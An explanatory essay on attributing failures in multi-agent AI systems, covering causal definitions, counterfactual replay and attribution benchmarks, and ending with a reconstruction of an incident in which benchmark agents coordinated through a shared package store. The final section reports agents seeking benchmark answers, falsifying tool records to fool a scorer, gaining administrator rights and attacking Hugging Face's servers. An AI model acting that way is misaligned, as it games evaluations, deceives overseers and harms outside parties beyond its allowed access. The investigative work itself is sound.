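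Halpern replies that the descriptions explain differently why the lamp goes on, and that extra variables should matter if we care about the mechanism. This seems right for the two Researchers, where adding the reads-from links changed the verdict for a good reason. But a log supported those links. If an investigator adds a variable that no record supports, the objection is serious, because another investigator could leave it out and reach a different verdict from the same evidence.

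Gössler and colleagues also complain that researchers in the field invent a definition, find a small story where it clashes with intuition, and then patch it. The stories are few, and people's intuitions about them vary. Halpern largely concedes the point, saying that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), he had already added a ranking of situations by how normal they are, so that an investigator can ignore far-fetched alternatives. The ranking resolves many of the awkward stories, but not the bodyguard case, where Triantafyllou and colleagues show that nothing counts as a cause of death under the modified definition with a plausible ranking.

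The alternatives may also have been impossible. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield note in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* that the standard models allow any change to any variable, while real agents act within permissions and procedures. If Deployer had corrected the setting, the outage would not have happened, but if it had only read access to the file, this doesn't show that it should have made the correction. The natural remedy is to consider only alternatives open to the agent, which requires a record of its permissions at the time.

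Working out whether an act caused an outcome can take too much computation. With 30 other facts, there are about a billion combinations to hold fixed, and Halpern proved that deciding whether a single act is a cause is NP-complete. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find causes without trying every combination.

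### Fault and legal liability

An agent is causally responsible if its act was an actual cause, and at fault if it did something it should not have done. An agent can be one without the other. The second Researcher made the same mistake as the first, but its write caused nothing. If Planner had told Researcher to use the wrong value, Researcher's write would still be a cause of the outage, though most people would put the fault with Planner. Chockler and Halpern say that their measures deliberately leave out intentions and the other options a person had, both of which matter for moral responsibility.

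The law also has its own definitions of cause. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of waste into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under his modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause, but he observes that the smaller one would typically be considered a contributing cause in law. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares his own definition with a legal test known as NESS, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The smaller company can meet that test if we count part of the larger company's waste separately, since 60 kilograms plus 20 of the other 100 would have been enough.

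Legal liability falls on people and firms, because a court can't make a software agent pay damages. According to *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation*, establishing liability takes convincing evidence of a fault and of a causal link from that fault to the damage. The link is especially hard to assess when there were several faults. Liability may also depend on a group of agents rather than one, so Gössler and Aştefănoaei let an investigator test several components together, since one company may have supplied them all.

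This could decide the case of the two Researchers. If one firm supplied both, correct behaviour by its products would have prevented the outage, and the firm can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that neither write passes the but-for test on its own. If each came from a different firm, either firm could argue that the other's mistake would have caused the outage anyway, and the reads-from link would be the evidence of whose setting Deployer used.

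## Replay and automated attribution of failures

Whether Researcher's write caused the outage depends on what would have happened without it, and no log records that. An investigator can try to find out through counterfactual replay, running the agents again from a recorded point with one action changed. Reliable answers can take hundreds of runs, so many researchers have instead tried software that reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step at fault.

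### How a replay works

Suppose the company wants to know whether Tester's "pass" made a difference. It would have to:

1. Restore all four agents to the moment before Tester sent the message. Each agent needs the exact text that was in its context, and the shared file and any undelivered messages must be as they were.
2. Replace the "pass" with a different message, such as "pass, version 7".
3. Let the agents continue, making new decisions from that point on.
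4. Record whether the service goes down.
5. Repeat this many times, both with the new message and with the original one, and compare how often the service goes down.

The repetition is necessary because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different endings. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents open-source software that works on this principle. An investigator can use it to force a different action, change a tool's result, edit the earlier text or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards. They can also change nothing and have the model choose again. If a failed run usually succeeds when the model redoes step 4, the choice at step 4 probably mattered.

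Redoing a step also redoes everything after it, so an early step that had nothing to do with the failure can look important because the rerun includes a later step that did. Suppose a six-step run went wrong at step 4. Reruns from steps 1, 2, 3 or 4 fail 30% of the time, and reruns from step 5 or 6 fail 95% of the time. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically detectable difference.

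With 20 reruns from each step, only about one of those from step 5 would succeed, which is too few to count, so the rule gives step 4. With 200 reruns, about ten would succeed, and the rule would give a later step. The answer can therefore depend on the number of reruns. Looking for the largest jump in the failure rate seems safer. Reruns from step 5 keep the original choice at step 4 and reruns from step 4 don't, so the jump from 30% to 95% measures the effect of that choice.

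### Why replays disagree

Turning off the random choice of words does not make a hosted model repeatable, because the small arithmetic differences described earlier remain. According to Shah, some current models don't let users turn the randomness down at all. A model on the investigator's own machine, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, did replay exactly. But an exact replay with one action changed shows only what happens for that seed, not how often the change would help.

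The outside world may also have changed since the original run. A file may have new contents, a website may have moved, or a payment may have gone through that shouldn't be repeated. Shah leaves tools with side effects out of scope and uses mock tools instead. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a testing tool that sits between an agent and its tools, records each call and can alter the response. An investigator could use such a layer to play back the recorded responses, but only until the changed action leads an agent to make a call that the original run didn't include. If Deployer received "pass, version 7" and asked the file store for a list of versions, there would be no recorded response to play back. The investigator would need a working copy of the store as it was that day.

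The original model may no longer be available, because providers withdraw old versions. Replaying the run on a successor still allows a fair comparison of the two messages, but the result describes the successor's behavior. If the successor avoids the outage even with the original "pass", that tells us little about the agent in the original run.

When agents work at the same time, a rerun can change the order of their actions. Researcher might take a few seconds longer and save the wrong setting after Deployer has read the file. The outage would then disappear even though Researcher had made the same mistake. Of the 36 orderings that the agents' messages allow, 15 put the write after the read. To test the content of the write and not its timing, the investigator has to make Deployer's read return Researcher's version in every rerun, which requires a log of reads as well as writes.

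### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose the service goes down in half of the reruns with the original message, and the investigator wants to be able to notice if the new message cuts this to 30%. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of runs needed with each message is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For rates of 50% and 30%, the result is 91 runs with each message, or 182 in all. Testing all ten events of the outage this way would take 1,820 runs. If the new message cut the rate only to 40%, a single comparison would need 385 runs with each message, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

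Small samples provide very little evidence about modest changes in failure rate. If 10 of 20 reruns fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. But if a wrong setting always brings the service down and a correct one never does, a handful of reruns will show the difference.

### Who&When and the decisive error

Most research on automated attribution builds on *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

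The definition leaves everything before the correction unchanged and adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes every later action correct too, so fixing even a harmless slip at step 2 would rescue a run that failed for an unrelated reason at step 10. The annotators presumably didn't read it that way, but they had to decide for themselves how much of the later run to assume would change.

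The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, in which agents tried to answer questions from two existing tests of general assistants. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) reports that an algorithm generated 126 of the systems and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours reading the logs and marking the responsible agent and step. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, so the benchmark has one answer per run and doesn't show which answers were hard to settle.

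Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the mistake in each log by reading it whole, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One's longer logs, the best accuracy for naming the step was 8.77%.

### Results since then

Newer results have largely superseded these figures. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified the right step in 52% of runs on the generated systems and 29.31% on Magentic-One, and the right agent in about 77% of runs on both.

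*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified the exact step responsible for 90.86% of 6,257 failures from a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its method counts words and word fragments in each log entry and learns from labelled failures which of two entries in the same run is more likely to be responsible, without reasoning about causes. Once trained, it takes about nine milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor.

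Who&When Pro uses deliberately inserted errors. On failures that arose naturally, the same method found the right step in 27.06% of 218 runs from one benchmark and 37.46% of 126 runs from another. Both were the best results in the comparison, but they are far below 91%.

Run length explains part of the gap, but I suspect not all of it. Runs in Who&When Pro average about six log entries, compared with 27 in the set of 218 natural failures, and picking an entry at random is right about 31% of the time in Who&When Pro and 9% in the natural set.

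Duan and colleagues masked the content words to hide what each entry was about, and the method still found the step in 86.75% of the artificial failures. Inserted errors may well have a recognisable style. *CatchBench* (2026), another benchmark, checks for this by requiring that no detector can win trivially by relying only on how a fault was inserted.

The method also transfers poorly to agent frameworks absent from its training data. When Duan and colleagues tested it on such frameworks, it found the step in 49.03% of runs, while always choosing the last entry would have been right in 49.38%. On the 218 natural failures, it was right 59 times, compared with 52 for Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose model not trained for this task. Qwen2.5-14B dates from 2024, so the best current models might do considerably better.

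### When "earliest" has no answer

When agents work at the same time, there is often no single earliest decisive error, and in those cases higher accuracy doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so the steps can be numbered and one decisive error is always the earliest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) still defines the task as finding the single earliest mistake that causes the failure.

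In the outage, Researcher's wrong setting (r2) is a decisive error, because the service would have stayed up with a correct setting. Tester's "pass" without a version (t3) is another. If Tester had written "pass, version 7", a Deployer acting correctly would have noticed that it had version 8 open and would have stopped. But r2 and t3 are concurrent, so neither is the earliest.

If the steps are numbered anyway, the answer depends on the numbering. Under Lamport's counters, the fault would lie with Researcher, or with Tester if Researcher had opened three files before writing. Sorting by clock time is no better, since inaccurate clocks reversed the two events in the earlier example. Even with perfect clocks, it is hard to see why a 50-millisecond gap should decide who was responsible when neither agent could have known what the other was doing.

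A definition for concurrent agents could keep every decisive error that has no other decisive error before it in the happens-before order. For the outage, this definition keeps both r2 and t3. It leaves out Deployer's decision to deploy, also a decisive error, because t3 happens before it. When agents take turns, it gives the same answer as the old definition.

Choosing the earliest error is a matter of taste. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which the run could still be saved, which in the outage might well be Deployer's. TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable. Under this rule, a later agent is responsible if it was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't. That agent is Tester if the wrong setting was already in the file when the test began. If Researcher wrote the setting after the "pass", Tester had nothing to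 catch, and Deployer is responsible instead, provided that checking the version was Deployer's job. The ten events don't show which of these happened.

### Building a graph from the log

Several methods turn the log into a causal graph before looking for the source of the failure. An investigator most needs to know whether the links in the graph come from records or from a model's reading of the text.

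*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) uses recorded links that combine happens-before with something like reads-from. A search backwards from the deployment could therefore reach Researcher's write, if the log identified the file in both places. AgentTrace collects everything the search reaches within a set number of links and ranks the candidates by a weighted score.

AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. But a step's position in the run makes up 70% of the weight in its score, and ranking by position alone got 87.3% right. Wang generated the failures from templates and placed 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3, so the method may largely have learned where the errors usually were. Wang argues that early mistakes do more damage in real systems too, which is plausible, but this test can't confirm it. The score also needs a position for every step,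 so the ranking of r2 and t3 would again depend on how someone had numbered them. Of the 28 failures that AgentTrace got wrong, 12 had more than one plausible cause.

CHIEF, the system that reached 52% on Who&When, uses a language model to work out the links. The model divides the log into subtasks, summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and connects these summaries. It also describes what each subtask should have achieved. Without rerunning anything, CHIEF then works backwards from the subtasks that fell short to the agents and steps involved, and discards mistakes that the agents later corrected.

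An example from that paper shows why the links matter. A run failed because the agents overlooked a condition about a five-minute walk. The fault could lie with the orchestrator, which assigned the search, or with the browsing agent, which carried it out, depending on whether the orchestrator passed the condition on. A record of the browsing agent's input would show which agent was at fault, so a model attributing the failure needs that input as well as the agents' outputs.

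*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) also has a language model propose the links, but under stricter conditions. A step can be linked to another only if it comes first in the log, the other would not have occurred without it, and it was enough to bring the other about. These conditions can exclude real links. When two Researchers make the same mistake, Deployer would have deployed a wrong setting even without the original Researcher's write. The link from that write therefore fails the second condition, although the file store recorded that Deployer read it. The first condition is a problem for concurrent steps, because their order in the log is arbitrary but determines which way a link may point.

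To test a suspected step, DCFA's language model rewrites the run up to that step as it should have gone, attaches the rest of the original log and predicts the outcome. In the combined log, later agents therefore still respond to messages they would not have received after the correction. Datta, Garg and colleagues raised the same objection to editing logs of ordinary programs. DCFA nevertheless improved step-level accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. If no single correction would save a run, DCFA chooses the one that reduces the failure most.

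A graph can also record little more than the order of the log. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) links each step only to the next one. If the log happened to list r2 just before t2, the graph would link Researcher's write directly to Tester's test, although no information passed between them.

### Rerunning agents and inserting faults

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replay to produce training data. They collected runs from six agent frameworks. For each failed run, a language model that had seen the correct answer proposed a correction to each step in order, and the agents reran from the corrected step. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error. For each successful run, they corrupted a randomly chosen action and kept the altered run if it failed. This gave them more than 2,000 labelled failures, on which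 they trained an eight-billion-parameter model to identify the cause of each failure from the log alone.

In one of their examples, a company's agents named the wrong region as having the highest infant formula sales. Attributing the failure was hard because a browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the evidence of this only appeared at step 11. A small untrained model attributed the failure to an error in running code at step 6, while the trained model traced it to step 2.

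The labels are uncertain because each correction is tested with only one rerun. Suppose a system fails 80% of the time and nothing in its first five steps affects this. One rerun from each of those steps would still produce at least one success 67% of the time, and a step that had no effect would get the label. Hints in the corrections could also produce wrong labels. The model that writes the corrections is told not to give away the full solution, but even a hint could make the run succeed and the corrected step look decisive.

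When given the correct answer to the task, the trained AgenTracer model identified the step that caused the failure in 42.86% of Who&When runs from generated systems and 20.68% of those from Magentic-One. Jiang and colleagues later tested several methods on AgenTracer's own kind of data. ASCon identified the step in 63.29% of runs, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 32.66% and AgenTracer in 22.41%.

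According to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), DoVer starts from a guess about the cause, edits the run at that point and reruns it to see whether the failure goes away. This takes far fewer runs than searching every step, but it can only confirm a cause that someone has already thought of.

Inserted faults can also test how much an investigator can learn from traces. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 runs from five systems, some with one of ten faults, such as a slow tool, a corrupted result or a call sent to the wrong agent. Each faulty run has a matching run with the same input and no fault. The investigator has to start from recorded telemetry with all signs of the inserted fault removed. This is closer to a real investigation than reading a tidy conversation.

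### Sharing the blame between steps

When two mistakes are both necessary for a failure, naming only one as the cause is misleading. The Shapley value divides the blame between them without needing to know which mistake came first.

Suppose the outage needs both a wrong setting and a "pass" without a version. If the agents chose again, Researcher would write a wrong setting 30% of the time and Tester would independently leave out the version 30% of the time. With both original actions in place, the service always goes down. If both agents choose again, it goes down 9% of the time, so the two actions together account for 91 percentage points. If only one agent chooses again, it goes down 30% of the time, so each action on its own appears to account for 70 points, for a total of 140. The Shapley value splits the 91 points equally, giving each action 45.5.

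Shah tested an artificial system with this structure and, from repeated reruns, estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps that mattered and almost none for a third. The main drawback is the number of reruns needed. Ten steps give 1,024 combinations of actions to keep or redo, and each combination needs many reruns, so Shah's software samples the combinations within a fixed budget.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids reruns by estimating everything from existing logs. The method combines each agent's Shapley value with a simulated estimate of how much better the run would have gone if that agent had performed normally. A separate procedure looks for the critical step by testing for statistical dependence between features of the steps. The paper reports up to 36.2% accuracy in identifying the critical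 step, and says that acting on the results raised the agents' task success rate by 22.4% on average.

The paper builds its graph of causes by recording which agent passed data to which and then reversing every link, on the grounds that performance depends on data in the opposite direction. This is puzzling because in the paper's own example, one agent collects bad data and so causes a second agent's analysis to fail. The cause and the data both go from the first agent to the second. Reversed links are sensible for a search that starts at the failure, but they don't show the direction of causation.

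The table compares these methods. The percentages come from different test data, so only those for Who&When are roughly comparable.

| Method | Source of the causal links | Accuracy for the step | Concurrency in the test data |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Wang, AgentTrace | Recorded order, messages and data use | 94.9% on generated failures | One domain imitates parallel work, but all steps have numbers |
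| Wang and colleagues, CHIEF | A language model's reading of the log | 52% and 29.31% on the two parts of Who&When | None |
| Wang and colleagues, DCFA | A language model's reading of the log | Up to 8.27% better than earlier methods on Who&When | None |
| Jiang and colleagues, ASCon | Recorded order of neighbouring steps | 63.29% on AgenTracer's data | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgenTracer | No graph; labels come from reruns and inserted faults | 42.86% and 20.68% on the two parts of Who&When | None |
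| Ma and colleagues | Data flow in the logs, plus statistical inference | Up to 36.2% on Who&When and a second benchmark | None in Who&When |
| Duan and colleagues, RecordRoute | No graph | 90.86% on inserted faults, 27.06% and 37.46% on natural ones | Several agents share a step number in 597 runs |

The 597 runs in the last row come closest to concurrency in these tests. Several agents act in the same numbered round, so the round number alone doesn't identify the agent at fault, and Duan and colleagues label the agent and the round together. This avoids putting the agents within a round in an arbitrary order. But a shared round number doesn't establish that the agents worked at the same time, and the rounds still form a single sequence.

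### Fuller records and more than one answer

Who&When's logs record each agent's output but not its input. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When. TraceElephant therefore records the full input to every step, along with the tool results and each system's design, for 220 failures from three agent systems. It also includes the software needed to rerun the agents.

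A language model that could search the full records found the right step in 30.3% of runs. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the agents to check the most likely candidates raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Recording what each agent read therefore looks like a better use of resources than replay, at least for this kind of system. The recorded inputs are also evidence of what reached each agent. However, TraceElephant assumes that one component acts at a time.

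Its annotators worked independently at first, and their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that such disagreement is often reasonable and that a benchmark should preserve it. In one of its examples, whether a step was a mistake depends on whether the agents should have searched the web first or could start by writing code.

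The MP-Bench benchmark has 289 logs. Three experts independently reviewed every step of each log, marked the steps they thought had contributed to the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of those single marks may be oversights or differences in strictness rather than defensible views, but readers can judge them from what the experts wrote.

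Language models then ranked the steps and were scored on how closely their rankings matched the experts' votes, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer, hand-designed runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from several companies raised the scores slightly, to up to 0.50 and 0.82. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. That probably explains part of the earlier poor results, but 0.44 on long runs is still well short of a perfect ranking, and a ranking score can't be compared directly with the share of steps that a model gets right.

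Like Who&When, MP-Bench uses runs in which agents take turns, and it contains no recorded causal links. But its format would suit the outage better than a single label, because the experts could mark both Researcher's write and Tester's "pass" without saying which came first. Their votes would show how many of them considered each step a mistake, but somebody would still have to rerun the agents to find out whether correcting that step would have kept the service up.

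## Tracing the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack

The four-agent outage was an invented example with ten events. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents, which had no vector clocks or trace identifiers because OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Wijk and two colleagues therefore had to work out the links between the agents afterwards. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their August 2026 report shows how much the methods can recover from real records.

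### The board and the attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task names a known vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to use it to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some tasks are impossible, though the benchmark's creators did not intend this.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But the sandboxes shared a store of software packages, where agents discovered they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents put over 70,000 messages and files there. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to fool whatever would score their work. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI was not running such a check. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face,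 mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

For tracing, the board resembles the settings file in the outage. No request passed from the writer of a message to its readers.

### Matching messages to agents

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy contained 1.2 million entries because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The reassembled entries made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. To trace a message, the investigators looked for the tool call that posted it and the agents that later read it. Each match gives a reads-from link between two transcripts. These links and the order of steps within each transcript form a happens-before graph, which can be built without a clock.

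To test how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random, excluding files. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, linked six more only to an agent, and couldn't link the last one to any agent. Given the sample size, the true share of messages traceable to an action could be from about 86% to 97%. Even at 93%, all the posting actions in a chain of ten messages would be on record only about half the time. When the action is missing, an investigator can often still identify the agent, but not where the message belongs in that agent's sequence of actions.

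The names on the messages were weaker evidence, because agents chose their own names and anyone could post under any of them. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had posted as another by mistake and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and posted 429 signed messages. Signatures can show that the same key signed two messages, but nothing tied a key to a particular agent. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

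It was also unclear what should count as reading a message. By the evening of 9 July, a listing of the board's top level was 14 megabytes. If listing the board counted as reading everything on it, nearly every earlier message would enter the causal past of every agent that looked. Wijk and colleagues counted a read only if the agent did something with the message. They used a language model to judge this and to score each read from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the agent did next.

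The result is a graph of apparent influence, which is much more useful than a graph of possible influence for finding the messages that mattered. But it can miss a message that affected an agent if the agent didn't mention it. The model also picked out only the five most important posts and ten most important reads in each context window.

The history of mailboxes on the board shows why the extra judgement is useful. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, a second agent created one, and the idea eventually spread. In its reasoning, the second agent described a break with the existing convention, and the investigators think it had the idea independently. Sorting by time would have credited the first agent instead. Later, another agent inspected a mailbox and explicitly copied the pattern, which is good evidence of influence.

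### What the first transcripts left out

On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, not 1,300. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators sampled 15 messages about the attack, they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

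The selection was probably also biased. A search for signs of intrusion is more likely to find agents that carried out the attack than agents that made requests or assigned work, so an investigator would see many actions and few of the requests behind them.

The gaps led to mistakes. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, referred to the first phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually the most active coordinator on the board. They also didn't learn that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool records until they examined the larger set.

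OpenAI chose the later transcripts with a simple search for the board's location. This method is easier to check and doesn't depend on what an agent did in the attack, but it misses agents that communicated only by other routes.

### Putting times on the actions

Because the transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 12:00 at one step and 12:10 twenty steps later, the method places the steps 30 seconds apart. But if the first of those steps took eight minutes, its estimated end is more than seven minutes too early.

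To measure the error, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These trials understate the error somewhat, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are most accurate where known times are plentiful. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The estimates for the ten that fell between known times were accurate to within a few minutes.

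The estimated times are good enough for following an attack over several days, but they can't establish which of two agents acted first when the actions were seconds apart. Agents posted 70,000 messages and files in the roughly 121 hours from the first message to the end of 13 July, an average of one every six seconds. During a typical 12-second error, they would have posted two more, and at the peak on 11 July, more than that. The board's entries had their own timestamps, which should help with the order of posts but don't show when anyone read a post.

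These errors matter only for events that no chain of messages connects. Three agents appear to have falsified tool records before the agent whose technique became popular did, but Wijk and colleagues say that inaccurate times could explain this. One apparent case is dated earlier than the board itself, which they think is an error.

### Resets, scripts and other channels

Some agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) reset, which returned the agents' memory to an earlier state and erased the recent part of their transcripts. Any messages they had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board.

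Vector clocks alone would not have handled this correctly. Suppose an agent posts a message as event 51 and is then reset to its state after event 50. Its next action will also be numbered 51. Anyone who read the earlier message already has a 51 for that agent, so comparing clocks would put the new action in the reader's causal past, even though the reader never learned of it. The remedy, as after a crash, is to treat the resumed agent as a new process, which here branches off after event 50.

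Background scripts can post messages after an agent's transcript ends. One sampled message appeared about three and a half hours later, posted by a script that sent a message whenever someone used a particular file-packing program. The investigators found the tool call that started the script, but they couldn't tell whether the agent was still running or only its container was. Other agents left scripts behind on purpose, to report on the scoring after their own runs had ended. Each script needs its own line of events, as a sub-agent does, because the agent may be responsible for setting up the script but didn't decide when it would post.

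Agents also communicated through other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the store, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully. Some links ran through Hugging Face itself. According to OpenAI, one agent got results from compromised servers without accessing the servers, by reading four files that were already in a public Hugging Face dataset. A copy of the board would not contain that link.

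### Falsified tool records

In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified tool records. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small experiments like this one. They found no transcript in which an agent had rewritten earlier entries, although many agents wanted to. Judging by their reasoning, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators.

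The count is a minimum, because the search missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified a record, and a more careful forgery would be harder to spot. The impossibility results for Byzantine processes also apply, so no analysis of the transcripts alone can guarantee that agents left nothing out. But the preparations for a forgery appear in the transcript, so a cautious investigator could trust the tool results before the preparations and look for a second source for anything after them. The copy of the board is a second source for messages, but there may be none for a command that an agent ran alone in its sandbox.

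OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues say that the falsified outputs are in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the difference.

Agents could have changed old messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the package store. The investigators saw failed attempts to change messages and think a successful one is unlikely, but their transcripts don't cover those last days.

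Much of the graph also depends on AI analysts. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Relying on them is a modest risk for matching a message to a tool call, because a person can compare the two texts, but a bigger risk for judging motives or importance, because those judgements are harder to check.

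### Two other accounts of the same days

OpenAI published its own table of events with times in UTC, so we can compare it with the times in the independent report.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Start of the main board | About 23:00 on 8 July | 16:01 on 8 July |
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40 on 10 July (two credentials) | 09:41 on 10 July (14 credentials) |
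| Hugging Face server discloses internal data | About 04:40 on 11 July | 04:38 on 11 July |
| Agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00 on 11 July | 16:07 on 11 July |

Three of the four times agree to within minutes. The times in the first row may differ because OpenAI dated the first entry and the investigators dated the first message, which the board's founder posted about seven hours after discovering that it could create entries. The agreement on the other three times is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because each side drew on the other's work to some extent.

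Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". In a later timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from logs on a code sandbox, and still described a single agent that ran on several OpenAI models. The agents had sent many of their requests through one hacked application on an outside cloud service, which may be why hundreds of them looked like a single agent. From its records, Hugging Face could tell what the attacker did and when, but not how the agents had divided the work.

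They were also poor evidence of motive. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' recorded runs, and 97 were interested in the scorer. The interest in the scorer could be identified only from the transcripts.

The two companies connected their investigations through identifiers known to both. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in and had seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its own records. The companies had no shared trace identifier, so the stolen credentials served as the link between their investigations.

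### Which agents caused the attack?

We can roughly trace how the agents got into Hugging Face. On 9 July, the founder of the board asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found some that people had exposed online, and posted them. On 11 July, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds more joined in. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran the first command on a Hugging Face server. Wijk and colleagues are guessing about one step, that an agent called MARB051 gave 38148c the job of finding credentials. They base this on 38148c's reasoning, which mentions reporting back to "MARB".

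It is hard to show that any one of these agents was necessary. The credentials were public, and other OpenAI agents had found exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. By the time JAN183411 succeeded, many others were trying the same thing. Without JAN183411, the attack might have come an hour later or might have stalled, and we can't determine which from the logs. This is the case of the two Researchers, but with hundreds of backups. If a measure reduces an agent's responsibility for each backup, every agent here would have very little responsibility.

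The most prominent coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In nine of 30 randomly sampled runs, the agent had received an assignment that came from this coordinator, directly or through others. With only 30 runs sampled, the true share of runs could be from about 17% to 48%.

That is a measure of reach. It shows how far the coordinator's instructions travelled, but not whether the agents would have acted differently without them. There are reasons to doubt that the coordinator was necessary. Many agents were already working on the same projects before it assigned them, and it was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the AI analysis found that only 25 had joined partly because of an assignment or division of labour. (The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.)

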